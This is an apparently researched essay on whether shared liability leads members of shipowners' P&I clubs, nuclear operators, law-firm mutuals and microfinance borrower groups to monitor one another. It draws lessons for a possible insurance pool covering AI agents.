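The club's managers decide whom to admit. According to Müntzing, they ask about the ship's age and condition, its cargoes and routes, the quality of its crew and management, the owner's other insurance and its past claims. They also need to know whether the owner could pay a later call. Under the British insurance law of 1906, which Müntzing describes, owners had to volunteer relevant facts even if the club hadn't asked. If an owner withheld one, the club could treat the contract as void or pay less.

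The ship must also be "in class", which means that a classification society has certified its technical condition. Classification societies are private organisations that survey ships repeatedly over their working lives. Most clubs accept certificates only from societies they consider reliable. The club can read several years of a ship's survey results, which give it some idea of how seriously the owner takes maintenance. However, the shipowner chooses and pays the society, and some owners switch societies in search of a lenient one, a practice known as class hopping.

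Partly for this reason, clubs carry out their own surveys. When Müntzing was writing, most clubs inspected ships that were more than ten years old. A classification society mainly checks whether a ship is seaworthy, while a club's surveyors also check whether it can carry cargo without damaging it, because damaged cargo is a common source of claims.

Surveys can still miss serious faults. US investigators traced the Dali's blackout to one loose signal wire in an electrical control room and concluded that the disaster was entirely preventable. A fellow shipowner would have had almost no chance of finding the wire, and a surveyor checking the ship's general condition might easily have missed it. Prosecutors have since charged the ship's operator and a technical superintendent with failing to report a known hazard to the Coast Guard, obstructing an investigation and making false statements.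 If the charges are true, people ashore concealed a danger they knew about, and a club can't account for hazards it doesn't know about when it sets premiums.

Müntzing considers the claims record, which covers up to ten years, the most important factor in deciding what to charge. About 90 percent of new entrants come from another club in the Group, which passes the record on, so an owner can't easily escape a bad record by changing clubs. Prices are so specific to each member that no two pay the same rate per ton. A club that has known an owner for many years can also better tell carelessness from bad luck, so it may treat one terrible year as misfortune and charge less than the record alone would justify.

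Pricing only partly controls risk, since an owner may still skimp on maintenance and gamble that nothing will go wrong. Müntzing remarks that shipowners are not known for avoiding risk. Similarly, when experienced officers are scarce, an owner would usually rather sail with an inexperienced crew than leave the ship idle, and the other members share the cost of any accident.

Exclusions leave some of the cost with the member. A club restricts cover for cargo if the ship strays unduly from its route. If the owner has promised a cargo customer better terms than the standard international rules provide, the owner pays the difference. The UK P&I Club's *Directors’ Report & Financial Statements* (2026) describes a condition that the Group's clubs added that year. A fire on a container ship in the UK Club had cost more than $100 million, and another club's ship then had a similar fire. Investigators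 suspect that customers had shipped dangerous goods without declaring them. The clubs now require members to write their transport contracts so that they can recover such losses from the customer. This puts pressure on customers, who are best placed to prevent the fires, but it doesn't require shipowners to check more containers.

A club can also drop a member. The UK Club reports that it kept removing "underperforming business" last year, even as its insured tonnage grew by 4.3 percent. Losing cover is serious for a shipowner because banks usually require insurance as a condition of a loan, and many countries won't let a ship into their ports without P&I cover. But the threat only works if other insurers are reluctant to take the owner on. Gallagher Specialty says competition among the clubs for new ships is at an all-time high, so an owner dropped by one club may well find another, probably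 at a higher price.

Liability claims can take years to settle, so members who leave by choice have to pay a release call, a single payment that covers what they still owe for losses from their years of membership. Müntzing found that release calls ranged from 5 percent to more than 50 percent of the advance call, which is the member's basic premium for the year.

Without a release call, the club might spend years chasing former members for payment, or the remaining members would have to cover what those members owed. The charge also makes it harder for the safest owners to leave when losses mount, and adverse selection usually begins with such departures. But it doesn't reward care, because careful owners pay it too, and it makes leaving a badly run club more expensive.

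Despite these powers, clubs rarely give their members orders. Müntzing observes that they rely mostly on incentives and advice, probably because the shipowner is both the managers' customer and, in effect, their employer. The UK Club offers free safety assessments, training courses and videos about past accidents. Some of the advice would be costly to follow, and a member can usually ignore it.

### Who does the watching

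Most of the people who check on shipowners are not shipowners. The UK Club insures 6,952 ships. Its members elect a committee of about thirty shipowners' representatives, and that committee elects the board. The board met five times last year. Because most directors are busy running shipping companies, the club hires a management firm, Thomas Miller, to do the daily work. A committee of the board advises on inspections and on standards for membership. Shipowners therefore help to set the rules that apply to their peers, but they pay professionals to enforce them. (The club now plans to buy Thomas Miller as part of a merger with another mutual, so its members would own the firm that checks on them.)

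Shipowners do judge one another directly when they decide discretionary claims. P&I rules can't list every liability that might arise at sea, so clubs can choose to pay for some that the rules don't mention. At the UK Club, the elected committee decides these claims, so a member with an unusual loss must persuade other shipowners to share it. That gives members some influence over one another's conduct, but only after the loss has happened.

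Individual members would struggle to do much more. Müntzing doubts that a shipowner could assess hundreds of fellow members, and notes that even one of the smallest clubs had more than 1,200 ships. Many members also compete with one another and don't want to reveal their finances or trading patterns. A Greek shipping company that was liable for the losses of the other companies in its part of a club once went to court to find out who they were. The club maintained that it didn't have to disclose the terms on which it insured them, and the dispute ended in arbitration.

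*Mutuality at a Distance?*, by the geographer Paul Bennett (2000), contrasts older mutuals, in which members of a community controlled risks through their social ties, with commercial insurance, which relies on central experts and calculation. The clubs combine the two. Managers set entry standards and prices, but they also work to maintain trust among members and depend on unwritten knowledge, much of it passed on by word of mouth. Many of the clubs are based in London, where the underwriters, who decide whom to insure and at what price, tend to know one another. They also talk to shipowners and brokers, so an owner with a bad reputation may have to pay more. This gossip is probably the closest that most shipowners come to monitoring their peers, and it works through the underwriters.

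Clubs have much stronger reasons than individual shipowners to care about one another's risks. There are only twelve clubs, they employ experts, and each pays a noticeable share of the others' large claims. If the twelve split the pool's $90 million equally, a claim that used it all would cost each club $7.5 million, whereas a shipowner might pay $6,000 towards another member's accident.

The theory of peer monitoring predicts that a small group with high stakes will do more to control its members, and the clubs seem to behave this way. They pass on claims records and agree on common conditions, as they did with dangerous goods. When Müntzing was writing, the Group's agreement also stopped a club from luring away another club's member with a lower price, on the grounds that the existing club knew best what to charge. These practices mainly control prices and contract terms, and the clubs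 still rely largely on the managers of the club that insures a particular ship to monitor its condition.

Müntzing concludes that mutual ownership gives the clubs no major advantage in judging new applicants, and that commercial insurers charging a fixed premium probably make much the same checks with the same kind of experts. Mutual ownership helps later, when the manager has to ask a member to do something inconvenient, because a manager who acts for the other members has more authority than one who acts for outside investors.

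A charterer (a company that hires ships) may make a doubtful claim against a shipowner. The shipowner, hoping to keep the charterer's business, may want the club to pay, while the other members would rather contest the claim. The club's manager can refuse on their behalf, so no shipowner has to quarrel with another. The same arrangement could help companies that run AI agents and are reluctant to confront their trading partners.

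### Have the clubs made ships safer?

The best-known study, Bennett's *Mutual risk* (2001), examined how far club members' common interest in avoiding losses changed each member's behaviour. Bennett concluded that the clubs make "a modest contribution" to safety and environmental regulation, with some potentially unfavourable effects on society. This is a judgement about how the clubs work, not a count of the accidents they have prevented.

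That number is hard to work out because there is no good comparison group. The clubs insure about nine-tenths of the world's tonnage, and the remaining ships differ in many other ways. Claims also vary widely from year to year. In the 2025 insurance year, the UK Club's large claims were the lowest in over a decade, and the value of its smaller claims fell by more than 10 percent even though it insured more tonnage. The club attributed this to being "on the right side" of volatile claims.

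Governments also inspect foreign ships in their ports and can detain those that fail. These inspections have a measurable effect on the chance of a very serious accident, but researchers haven't been able to detect an effect on less serious ones. If a ship in a P&I club becomes safer, the port officials, the classification society and the club may each have contributed.

International treaties complicate the picture because they also regulate shipowners' safety practices. In the late 1990s the International Safety Management code began to require shipowners to adopt procedures for avoiding human error. Some types of ship had to comply by July 1, 1998, and others had longer. The Swedish Club, which insures both ships and liabilities, compared the two groups over four years. Claims for the ships with the early deadline fell by about 30 percent relative to the others, according to MarineLink's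 *ISM Compliant Ships Make Fewer Claims* (1999).

The study covered only one year after the deadline, and the two groups contained different types of ship, so 30 percent may overstate the effect of the code. But if all the ships were in the Swedish Club, as seems likely, both groups faced the same insurer's controls throughout, so belonging to a mutual can't explain why one group improved more. The comparison suggests that a binding rule led to an improvement that the club's own incentives had not.

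Clubs can help governments enforce such rules. In *Environmental governance and private actors* (2000), Bennett describes how governments enlist the clubs by making shipowners liable for harm and requiring them to carry insurance. In return, the clubs gain a say in how governments design the rules, and Bennett warns that private interests could determine the aims of policy.

This is a real danger, because a club can reduce its bills by lobbying for lower liability as well as by making ships safer. According to some of Müntzing's sources, the International Group single-handedly defeated a European proposal to impose unlimited liability on certain types of ships. The UK Club still calls limits on liability a "cornerstone" of insurable risk. These limits make losses easier to insure, but they also leave victims with part of the cost and reduce what shipowners save by avoiding accidents. In Heckathorn's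 models, a group could unite against the authority instead of policing itself, and the clubs do this openly through lobbyists.

### What an AI pool would have to do without

A surveyor can board a ship and examine its hull, engines and cargo holds, and most of the findings will still be true a month later. An operator can change an AI agent's permissions in an afternoon, and a developer can update the underlying model even if the operator does nothing. A pool that inspected its members once a year would often be relying on findings about agents they no longer used. Software is easier to inspect than a ship in one way, since a pool could run a copy of an agent through thousands of trial tasks. But the agent's behaviour also depends on the accounts and data it can reach in real use, so the pool would need continuing access to its members' systems, and shipowners already hesitate to show their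 rivals much less than that.

AI also lacks established classification societies. A P&I club starts with a certificate and years of survey results from a ship's classification society, and adds its own checks where it has doubts. The nearest equivalents for AI agents are new standards such as AIUC's. An AI pool would have to adopt one of these standards before anyone knew how well it predicted losses, or write its own. If each operator could choose and pay its own certifier, it would have the same reason as a shipowner to look for a lenient one.

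Most companies haven't run AI agents for long enough to have a useful claims record. Even a year without claims may be a poor guide to the next if the company changes models, whereas a shipping company's maintenance and crewing habits change more slowly. A lack of data needn't prevent a pool from forming, since the early P&I clubs also insured risks that Lloyd's underwriters couldn't assess. But the lack of data weakens the control the clubs now depend on most and leaves the pool more exposed to adverse selection.

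Compulsory cover may be the hardest of these conditions to do without. A port can turn away an uninsured ship, which gives the shipowner a reason to accept surveys, conditions and release calls. Most companies can deploy an AI agent without proof of insurance, so a company that dislikes a pool's inspections can stay out. Even in shipping, enforcement is incomplete. The Maritime Executive's *Though Balance Sheets are Strong, P&I Clubs Face Risk From Major Casualties* reports that insurers worry about the "shadow fleet", whose ships may be sailing without proper insurance.

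## Did shared liability lead nuclear operators and law firms to inspect one another?

Federal law requires owners of American nuclear reactors to join a pool in which each helps pay for a severe accident at any other reactor in the country. They also submit to regular inspections by a body the industry set up. The dates and the sums involved make it unlikely that the shared payments led to these inspections, although some writers on AI say they did. Large American law firms are a better example of shared losses leading to inspection, but nobody has shown that their inspections prevent many claims.

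### What each reactor's owner would pay

Suppose an accident at one reactor does $10 billion of damage to the public. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of ordinary insurance companies, pays the first $500 million. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owners of the 95 reactors in the scheme then owe the other $9.5 billion, or $100 million for each reactor. This payment is officially called a retrospective premium because it is due only after an accident.

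An owner can owe at most about $158 million per reactor for one accident, which would raise about $15 billion in all, according to the *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* from the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors. A 5 percent surcharge could bring the total, including the first $500 million, to about $16.3 billion. If the damage exceeds that, Congress decides whether to provide more. Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in a year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), so in the example they would have just over four years to pay.

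The payment does not depend on risk. A well-run plant owes as much per reactor as a badly run one, and the owner of the reactor that had the accident owes no more than the others. Even San Onofre Unit 1 in California, which no longer operates, still counts as one of the 95. An owner can reduce this expected cost only by making an accident less likely, at its own plant or at someone else's.

Suppose a thorough inspection would lower the yearly chance of the $10 billion accident at one reactor by one in 10,000. The inspection would save the owner of any other reactor about $10,000 a year on average, and all the owners together $950,000. The saving to one owner wouldn't pay for a team of nuclear engineers, but in principle a shared payment of this size could lead an industry to set up a joint inspectorate.

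The cap weakens that incentive for the worst accidents. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, where three reactors released radiation, has done more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the American industry's liability for a similar accident would be capped at $47.8 billion. Critics call the cap an unjustified subsidy. Supporters reply that victims can count on the money and might wait longer for it in the ordinary courts.

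No owner has ever had to make the payment. The accident that led to the most claims was the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Insurers eventually paid about $71 million of the $140 million available in first-layer cover.

### INPO and the sleeping operators

The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later in 1979, in response to the accident. INPO sends teams to examine how each plant works, and they present their findings to the utility's chief executive in person. In the 1980s it rated plants on a scale where 5 was the worst. A poorly rated plant could expect follow-up visits and an early return by the inspectors. Executives from other utilities sometimes joined the teams as advisers, but INPO's own staff led the work, much as professional managers do most of the checking for the shipowners' clubs.

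An unusually full record survives for Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant that Philadelphia Electric ran. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote a twelve-page letter to a committee of the utility's board, and the utility's president, Austin (1988), forwarded it to the NRC.

Pate traced the warnings to December 1984, when inspectors found clear evidence of declining performance and told the chief executive they were worried about supervision, standards and "culture". A year later INPO gave the plant its lowest rating. Managers reacted so defensively that INPO sent a special letter. In March 1986 operators mishandled the reactor's control rods, and Pate met the top executives privately to complain that the utility hadn't trained its staff on similar mistakes at other plants. An inspector who visits the whole industry is well placed to pass on such lessons.

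INPO found some improvement in October 1986 and raised the rating to 4. In the months before April 1987, operators slept on duty and played video games in the control room, but INPO's inspectors didn't discover this. The utility had hired six engineers from General Electric to help make the operators more professional. The engineers complained to managers, and when nothing improved, they told the NRC, which ordered the plant to shut down on March 31, 1987.

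The utility's executives mostly blamed the operators. Pate told the board committee in August that the company's basic approach to running its reactors hadn't changed, and in September INPO gave Peach Bottom the lowest rating again. In the January letter, Pate called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". Pate wrote that operators and plant managers had lost their jobs but that nobody at headquarters appeared to have been held accountable for the failure. Pate asked the utility to send copies of the letter to every director, the NRC, the plant's co-owners and Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the mutual that insures nuclear plants' own property.

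When Austin forwarded the letter on January 29, he wrote that senior management accepted full responsibility but the letter raised "no new substantive issues". He resigned five days later, according to TMIA (2019), a Pennsylvania campaign group. An NRC transcript shows that Philadelphia Electric also had a new chairman and chief executive by the time the commissioners met to discuss restarting the plant.

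The letter probably hastened these departures, but the NRC had already kept the plant closed for nine months. Replacement electricity was costing the utility an extra $5 million a month, according to a newspaper report that TMIA cites. The NRC's chairman had also publicly rebuked the executives, and a spokesman told the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1987) that it was the strongest tongue-lashing he had ever heard the chairman give. The later fine of $1.25 million, a record according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988), was small compared with the cost of the closure.

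INPO had identified the underlying problem more than two years before the shutdown, and it kept pressing after the utility announced it had reorganised. But its warnings didn't produce enough change without a regulator that could stop the plant from earning money.

### Was the shared payment the cause?

In an essay on what AI could learn from nuclear insurance, Reddy argues that the retrospective payment gave every operator a stake in every other operator's safety. Reddy attributes the emergence of INPO partly to operators realising that another operator's negligence could cost them money.

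Congress introduced the shared payment in 1975, but the industry did not create INPO until four years later, within months of an accident that cost other owners nothing under the scheme. The payment was also small then, at most $5 million per reactor. The inspection in the earlier example, which cut the yearly chance of an accident by one in 10,000, would have saved the owner of another reactor at most $500 a year. Congress raised the limit to $63 million only in August 1988, after the events at Peach Bottom. While that plant was idle, Philadelphia Electric spent as much on replacement electricity each month as it could have owed, per reactor, for another utility's accident.

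The political scientist Joseph Rees offers a more convincing explanation in *Hostages of Each Other*, which draws on more than a hundred interviews and describes nuclear safety before Three Mile Island as appalling. The accident set off a crisis of confidence that threatened the industry's existence. Another accident at any plant might have turned the public against the whole industry or led the government to impose much harsher rules. Utilities therefore had good reason to worry about their weakest member, even if the law had never required them to share damages. Trout, who favours a mutual for AI developers, likewise lists damage to the industry's reputation among the likely consequences of an AI accident on the scale of Three Mile Island.

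Rees credits INPO with much of the improvement that followed, and calls the arrangement "communitarian regulation". Others give more of the credit to outside pressure. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* traces the industry's safety culture to protesters who learned enough engineering to identify particular plants' faults. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) presents evidence that plants became safer once the industry lost the favourable political and regulatory treatment it had enjoyed since the 1950s. These explanations are hard to separate because every large American reactor faced the shared payment, the NRC and INPO at the same time. At Peach Bottom, at least, the NRC spotted the trouble without depending on INPO. It had imposed a $200,000 penalty in June 1986 for operators' errors and warned the chief executive about complacency, as it later recounted.

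Shared losses may have mattered more through NEIL, whose members are the utilities that own nuclear plants. As a condition of insurance, NEIL asked Philadelphia Electric to have INPO send NEIL every evaluation of the company's reactors, and the company agreed in November 1984. The NRC requires each site to carry at least $1.06 billion of property cover for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor, and only NEIL now sells it. A utility that lost this cover would break the rules it must follow to operate. NEIL can therefore act on a bad report in a way the Price-Anderson scheme, with its equal payments, doesn't allow.

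NEIL's example supports a narrower claim than Reddy's. The mutual gained access to inspections that already existed and made them matter more. The retrospective payment is now large enough to give owners some reason to keep paying for INPO, though they would have strong reasons to do so anyway.

### Who gets to read the findings

INPO doesn't publish its ratings, and it marked Pate's letter private and confidential. The case for secrecy is that managers will admit more to an inspector if the admission won't appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit.

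Confidentiality didn't make Philadelphia Electric candid, however. After the shutdown, the company interviewed many of the operators' co-workers, but in December 1987 it refused to let INPO read the interviews. It relented only after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to know the facts. INPO's reviewer found a stack of documents about seven inches thick, with no written analysis or summary. The misconduct was more serious than the company had reported, and allegedly included an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

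INPO gave Peach Bottom its lowest rating more than a year before the shutdown, but people who lived near the plant couldn't find this out from INPO. An industry that shares a reputation has a motive to correct its members' faults in private, but also to keep quiet about any faults it fails to correct, as in the earlier theory of concealment. NEIL, the insurer that would have to pay, did receive INPO's reports. The NRC learned about the operators from the engineers, who had no duty to protect the industry's reputation.

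### Why rival law firms let each other in

The largest mutual for American law firms, the Attorneys' Liability Assurance Society (ALAS), also dates from 1979. Its founders had lived through a shortage of liability insurance in the mid-1970s and no longer trusted commercial insurers to stay in the market. ALAS started with about thirty firms and now covers more than 220, with nearly 80,000 lawyers, according to its *Our Story*. It initially kept out New York firms and charged Californian ones more, so firms in both places formed their own smaller mutuals.

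These firms compete for the same clients, yet they show one another their finances, growth plans and malpractice claims. To find out why, Baker and Swedloff interviewed 53 lawyers, brokers and insurance staff for *Mutually Assured Protection Among Large U.S. Law Firms* (2017). Earlier interviewees recommended many of the later ones, so the sample isn't random, but it includes people from most of the leading organisations in a small and secretive market.

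Members most often joined for stability. Several assumed they could buy cheaper cover elsewhere, but wanted an insurer that would still offer cover after a bad year. They also trusted a mutual to pay claims without looking for reasons to refuse. Membership carried some prestige too, and firms were comfortable sharing risk with others that had a reputation to protect.

Members put up with a good deal of inspection in return. The most intrusive checks take place at MPC, a mutual of nine firms that began in San Francisco. Its members audit one another every year. One outsider described auditors walking through the hallways and asking people at random whether they had read the manual. ALAS audits extensively too, but less often. It relies more on a permanent staff of former law-firm partners, whom members can call with difficult questions, such as whether a new client's interests conflict with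 an existing one's. Each member firm also appoints a partner to pass on ALAS's advice.

Some of the pressure comes from embarrassment. One respondent had watched partners squirm as a mutual displayed their firms' claims at a meeting. Some of them later told their colleagues that they didn't want to be "the poster child at the next board meeting". Shipowners in a club of thousands rarely face each other like this. The people at the law firms' meetings also pay for the mistakes they are shown, unlike those at the nuclear operators' meetings.

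MPC's stricter audits fit the theory that small groups monitor more. ALAS bears the first $5 million of a claim above the firm's own retention and buys reinsurance for the rest. If each mutual divided another member's $5 million loss in proportion to how many lawyers each firm employed, a firm of 500 lawyers would pay about $41,000 in ALAS and about $357,000 in MPC, nearly nine times as much, based on the membership figures in Baker and Swedloff's study. MPC's members also know each other better, so familiarity may explain its stricter audits as much as money does.

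Lawyers may accept these checks more readily because they come from other lawyers. A member of one mutual told Baker and Swedloff that the mutual does push things on its members, "but we own it, and we direct it to do so". But Baker and Swedloff also cite research by the law professor John Rappaport, who found that some American towns choose commercial insurers over municipal pools because those insurers interfere less with their police. If AI operators felt the same way, a pool with strict inspections would drive away the companies that most needed inspecting.

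### Do members make fewer mistakes?

The insurers in the study disagreed about the mutuals' results. One commercial insurance executive recalled that MPC had "unbelievably good results", which its members attributed to peer review. Another said that ALAS, despite its reputation for preventing losses, had a claims history no better and no worse than the commercial market's. Neither gave figures to settle the question, and the smaller mutuals don't publish annual reports.

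Better results wouldn't prove that the inspections worked, either. ALAS turns away firms whose claims record or risk management falls short, and the time partners must spend on joining may put off less careful firms. A mutual could therefore have few claims because its members were already careful when they joined. Comparing members with other firms could also understate the benefit, since commercial insurers and brokers have copied the mutuals' services. Aon, a large insurance broker, set up its own loss-prevention unit to compete with ALAS.

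None of those interviewed thought that insurance made lawyers careless. Baker and Swedloff conclude that if the mutuals have an advantage, it is that they get lawyers to do more than they otherwise would. A partner who has to explain the firm's practices to its peers twice a year may think harder about them, even if the peers offer no useful advice.

The mutuals also keep members that could apparently save money by leaving. ALAS charges every firm the same price per lawyer for the same cover and retention, while the smaller mutuals adjust their prices for especially good or bad records. According to a commercial insurer, an ALAS firm with a spotless ten-year record could probably have paid 30 to 35 percent less elsewhere in 2014. Yet when Baker and Swedloff wrote, no firm had left MPC for the commercial market, and most of the firms that had left ALAS had merged with other members.

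One broker said that lawyers' fear of losing cover had faded because the people now running firms were in high school during the last great insurance shortage, in the 1980s. ALAS has still continued to grow. It has gained 38 members since 2020, including 16 of the country's 200 largest firms, according to its *Key Attributes of Our Mutual Company*.

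## What do experiments on joint liability find?

Most experiments on joint liability involve small loans to poor borrowers, because the Grameen Bank and its imitators made group lending common. When a bank in the Philippines released some of its borrowers from the duty to repay one another's loans, they seem to have monitored one another less, but they kept repaying about as well as before, with no clear increase in the bank's losses.

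Joint liability could change how much members monitor one another, how much care they take with their own affairs, and how large the losses are. Any of these can change without the others. For example, borrowers may learn that a neighbour is in trouble and do nothing, and losses may stay low because the bank already checks everyone.

The table shows four field studies. *Group versus individual liability* (Giné and Karlan, 2014) reports two trials in the Philippines, and *The Impacts of Microfinance* (Attanasio, Augsburg and colleagues, 2015) reports one in Mongolia. In all three, the kind of loan the bank offered was chosen at random. *Social Connections and Group Banking* (Karlan, 2007) examines Peruvian groups in which everyone was jointly liable, but some members happened to live closer together than others.

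| Study | Who took part | What differed | Repayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines, existing borrowers | 169 lending centres with about 3,300 women at the start | 80 centres dropped joint liability | No clear change |
| Philippines, new villages | 124 villages, of which 68 got a centre | Joint liability, individual liability, or joint liability for the first loan only | No clear difference |
| Mongolia | 1,148 women in 40 villages | Group loans in 15 villages, individual loans in 15, neither in 10 | Similar for both kinds of loan |
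| Peru | 616 borrowers, all jointly liable | How many group members lived nearby or shared the borrower's culture | Default 7.2 percentage points lower with more neighbours, and 3.9 points lower with more members of the same culture |

### Taking joint liability away

The Green Bank of Caraga gave women in the Philippines first loans of about $18 to $90 to expand their small businesses. The women made repayments at a weekly meeting. If one missed a payment, the other four members of her group owed it. If they couldn't pay, the whole lending centre, which typically started with 15 to 30 members, had to. Shipowners' clubs share large claims in similar layers.

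Between August 2004 and May 2005, the bank told the members of 80 randomly chosen centres that they no longer owed one another's debts. Researchers often saw groups clap at the news. The members still met every week and made their payments together.

The bank's records run to May 2007. Among existing clients, the share of money unpaid when a loan fell due was 0.1 percentage points lower under individual liability, with a margin of error of 0.2 points. But only about 0.2 percent of the money was overdue on average, so joint liability could have prevented very little default.

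The evidence is weaker for clients who joined later. About 13 percent of them were still behind a month after their loans fell due. The estimated rate was 2.5 percentage points higher under individual liability, but the data are compatible with anything from a 1-point fall to a 6-point rise.

Joint liability seems to have made members better informed about each other's repayments. Researchers asked them how many weekly payments each of the others had missed in the past three months. Under individual liability, new clients' answers were off by an extra 0.26 payments, compared with an average error of about 0.65. They were also worse at predicting who would miss a payment next. Giné and Karlan interpret this as less monitoring, but note that members may have stopped hearing about missed payments once they no longer had to help cover them.

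Borrowers showed no sign of becoming less careful. Existing clients in both kinds of centre reported difficulty repaying about equally often. They also ran similar businesses with similarly variable sales, although these are rough measures of risk. Joint liability may have produced some monitoring in this trial, but that monitoring didn't measurably increase care or reduce losses.

The trial in new villages is harder to interpret, because the bank's credit officers didn't open a centre in every village. They opened one in 27 of the 43 villages assigned to joint liability, 23 of the 41 assigned to individual liability, and only 18 of the 40 where joint liability would end after the first loan. Chance could explain some of the gap, but the researchers heard that officers were unwilling to lend without guarantors in certain areas. If officers skipped the riskiest villages when they had no guarantors,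 the similar repayment rates make individual liability look safer than it was.

### Why borrowers kept repaying

The bank already did much of the work that joint liability was supposed to give to peers. It visited applicants' businesses before lending, and borrowers who repaid on time could expect larger loans. After the change, peers were less likely to force members out, and credit officers were more likely to do so. Karlan and Giné's *Peer Monitoring and Enforcement*, an earlier account of the first trial, concluded that banks can monitor and enforce loans just as well as peers can.

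However, someone has to pay for the bank's work. Officers' diaries showed no extra time at the existing centres that had switched to individual liability. In the new villages, officers spent about 90 minutes more a week handling repayments at each individual-liability centre, compared with an average of 108 minutes across all the centres. Like the bank, a liability pool has to choose between relying on its members and paying an inspector.

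The women also still felt social pressure after the change, because they had to repay in front of their neighbours. After a centre dropped joint liability, clients with weak ties to its other members were more likely to fall behind than similar clients elsewhere who were still jointly liable. This was especially true of those who sold little to other members. Borrowers whose customers can see whether they repay have a reason to do so even without joint liability. If companies behave the same way, joint liability would add less incentive among regular trading partners than among companies that have little to do with one another.

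The women seem to have made somewhat fewer loans to each other outside the bank after the change, which counts against another possible explanation, that they kept helping one another voluntarily.

The bank also did not fully enforce joint liability. It was already giving new loans to members in good standing while others in their group were in default, so removing joint liability from the Philippine centres took away less pressure than you would expect from the contract.

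Giné and Karlan also suggest that peer screening and monitoring may make a difference only in extreme circumstances, and that there may have been too few of these in three years to affect the averages. This possibility matters more for liability pools, because they exist mainly to pay for rare, very large losses. A trial in which almost everyone repaid small loans is weak evidence of how a pool's members would behave before or after such a loss.

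In the Mongolian trial, repayment was similar for group and individual loans although neither required public repayment meetings, so such meetings can't be the only reason borrowers repay. According to *Group Lending versus Individual Lending in Mongolia*, a summary by the poverty research network J-PAL, borrowers had put up collateral for 91 percent of the individual loans. The trial therefore mostly compared joint liability with the threat of losing one's own property. That threat works like a retention that a company must deposit in advance, and it seems to have protected the lender about as well as joint liability did.

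The Mongolian group loans had other benefits. Women in villages with group loans were 9 percentage points more likely to own a business than women in the comparison villages, where 39 percent owned one, and their households consumed 14 percent more food. Individual loans had no significant effect on business ownership or food consumption. A liability pool could likewise be worth joining for the cover it provides, even if it didn't make anyone more careful.

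Some evidence does favour joint liability. When a lender in India switched from individual to joint liability, its borrowers missed fewer payments. But Giné and Karlan note that the lender also changed the interest rate, the instalment size and the way borrowers paid, so joint liability may not have been the cause.

### Who stays away from shared debts

The Philippine centres without joint liability grew faster, attracted more new clients and were 13.7 percentage points less likely to close. About 37 percent of all centres closed during the study. The new clients also had less trouble repaying than those who joined centres with joint liability. This suggests that some good borrowers had stayed away because they didn't want to pay for others. Giné and Karlan found no sign that bad borrowers joined as well.

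This kind of adverse selection is a risk for liability pools, and it arose even though members could refuse applicants. *A little skin in the game* (2018) starts from the same concern, that people may avoid joint-liability loans because other borrowers might be careless. The paper tests a hybrid between joint liability and an ordinary loan backed by collateral. The equivalent in a liability pool would be for each member to bear part of its own losses (a retention) and share the rest.

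Existing members were also more likely to know newcomers well under individual liability, where they didn't owe one another's debts, than under joint liability. Giné and Karlan suggest that people are more willing to invite friends and relatives when they won't have to punish them for defaulting. A company might likewise be reluctant to bring an important customer into a pool that could later require it to report that customer.

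### How much members knew in Peru

FINCA-Peru, a lender in the Andean town of Ayacucho, put applicants on a waiting list and formed a new group whenever the list reached 30 names, so some women had more neighbours in their group than others did by chance. Karlan studied the women who had joined without an invitation from a member, so the results can't come from members choosing reliable friends.

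About one in five of these women defaulted on some part of her first loan. An increase from 6 to 32 percent in the share of her group living within a ten-minute walk reduced her chance of default by 7.2 percentage points. An increase from 8 to 28 percent in the share with a similar culture, judged by language, dress and hairstyle, reduced it by 3.9 points. These effects are large, but they come from comparing closer and more distant members of joint-liability groups, so Karlan warns against concluding that group loans work better than individual ones.

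FINCA never lost money, because the women's savings covered every default. Its record therefore doesn't show that members prevented defaults. A liability pool could likewise compensate every victim while its members had as many accidents as before.

Karlan later surveyed 28 groups of women who met every week and whose lender regularly told them to keep an eye on one another. He asked current members about everyone who had recently left or defaulted, which produced 1,900 pairings of a member with someone who had defaulted. The member recognised the person's name in 778 of these pairings and correctly reported the default in 305, or 16 percent. Members were much more likely to know about a default if they had visited the person's business, but they had done so in only about 1 percent of all the pairings.

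Karlan found that living nearby didn't make members better informed about defaults, after controlling for other ties such as having known the person before joining. Neighbours may therefore have repaid more to protect their reputation, or out of goodwill, rather than because others were watching them more closely. Culturally similar members were better informed, so monitoring is a more convincing explanation in their case.

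Members punished some defaulters, but mildly. When a member believed someone had left owing money, the friendship had worsened in 12 percent of cases, compared with about 3 percent otherwise. Only 2 percent said they traded less with the person, compared with 0.7 percent otherwise. If people seldom give up trade to punish a neighbour who cost them money, companies may also be slow to give up a valuable customer.

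Groups also forgave some defaults. Karlan asked about 44 women who had defaulted but stayed in their groups. In 38 of these cases, at least one other member mentioned a misfortune or said that the woman had explained herself to the group. Defaulters with closer ties to other members were more likely to stay. Their peers may have been better able to tell that they were unlucky, as the managers of a shipowners' club can with a long-standing member. Or they may have been protecting their friends. The interviews support the first explanation, but the statistics are consistent with both.

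### Laboratory groups

Laboratory experiments can vary the cost of monitoring on its own, which is hard to do in a real bank. *Moral hazard and peer monitoring in a laboratory microfinance experiment* (Cason, Gangadharan and Maitra, 2012) compared group loans, where borrowers could pay to monitor one another, with individual loans that the lender monitored. When monitoring was cheaper for peers than for the lender, group lending led to more monitoring, more loans and higher repayment. When monitoring cost both the same, group and individual loans performed similarly. Joint liability helped mainly because the borrowers who shared the losses could monitor more cheaply than the lender.

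Members aren't always careful, even when they have good information about one another. *Microfinance Games*, an experiment in Peru by Giné, Karlan and two co-authors, found that joint liability led borrowers to take more risk when they knew one another's investment plans. But they took much less risk when they could choose their partners, because cautious borrowers grouped together.

Greg Fischer ran a similar experiment in Chennai, India. Borrowers with limited information about one another took more risk under joint liability, since their partners would pay for some of their failures. Requiring partners to approve each project in advance reduced this extra risk-taking. An AI pool could copy this rule by asking other members to approve any new power for an agent, such as permission to make payments without a human's consent. Members would then have to look at each request, whereas a pool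 that only bills them after an accident doesn't require them to check anything in advance.

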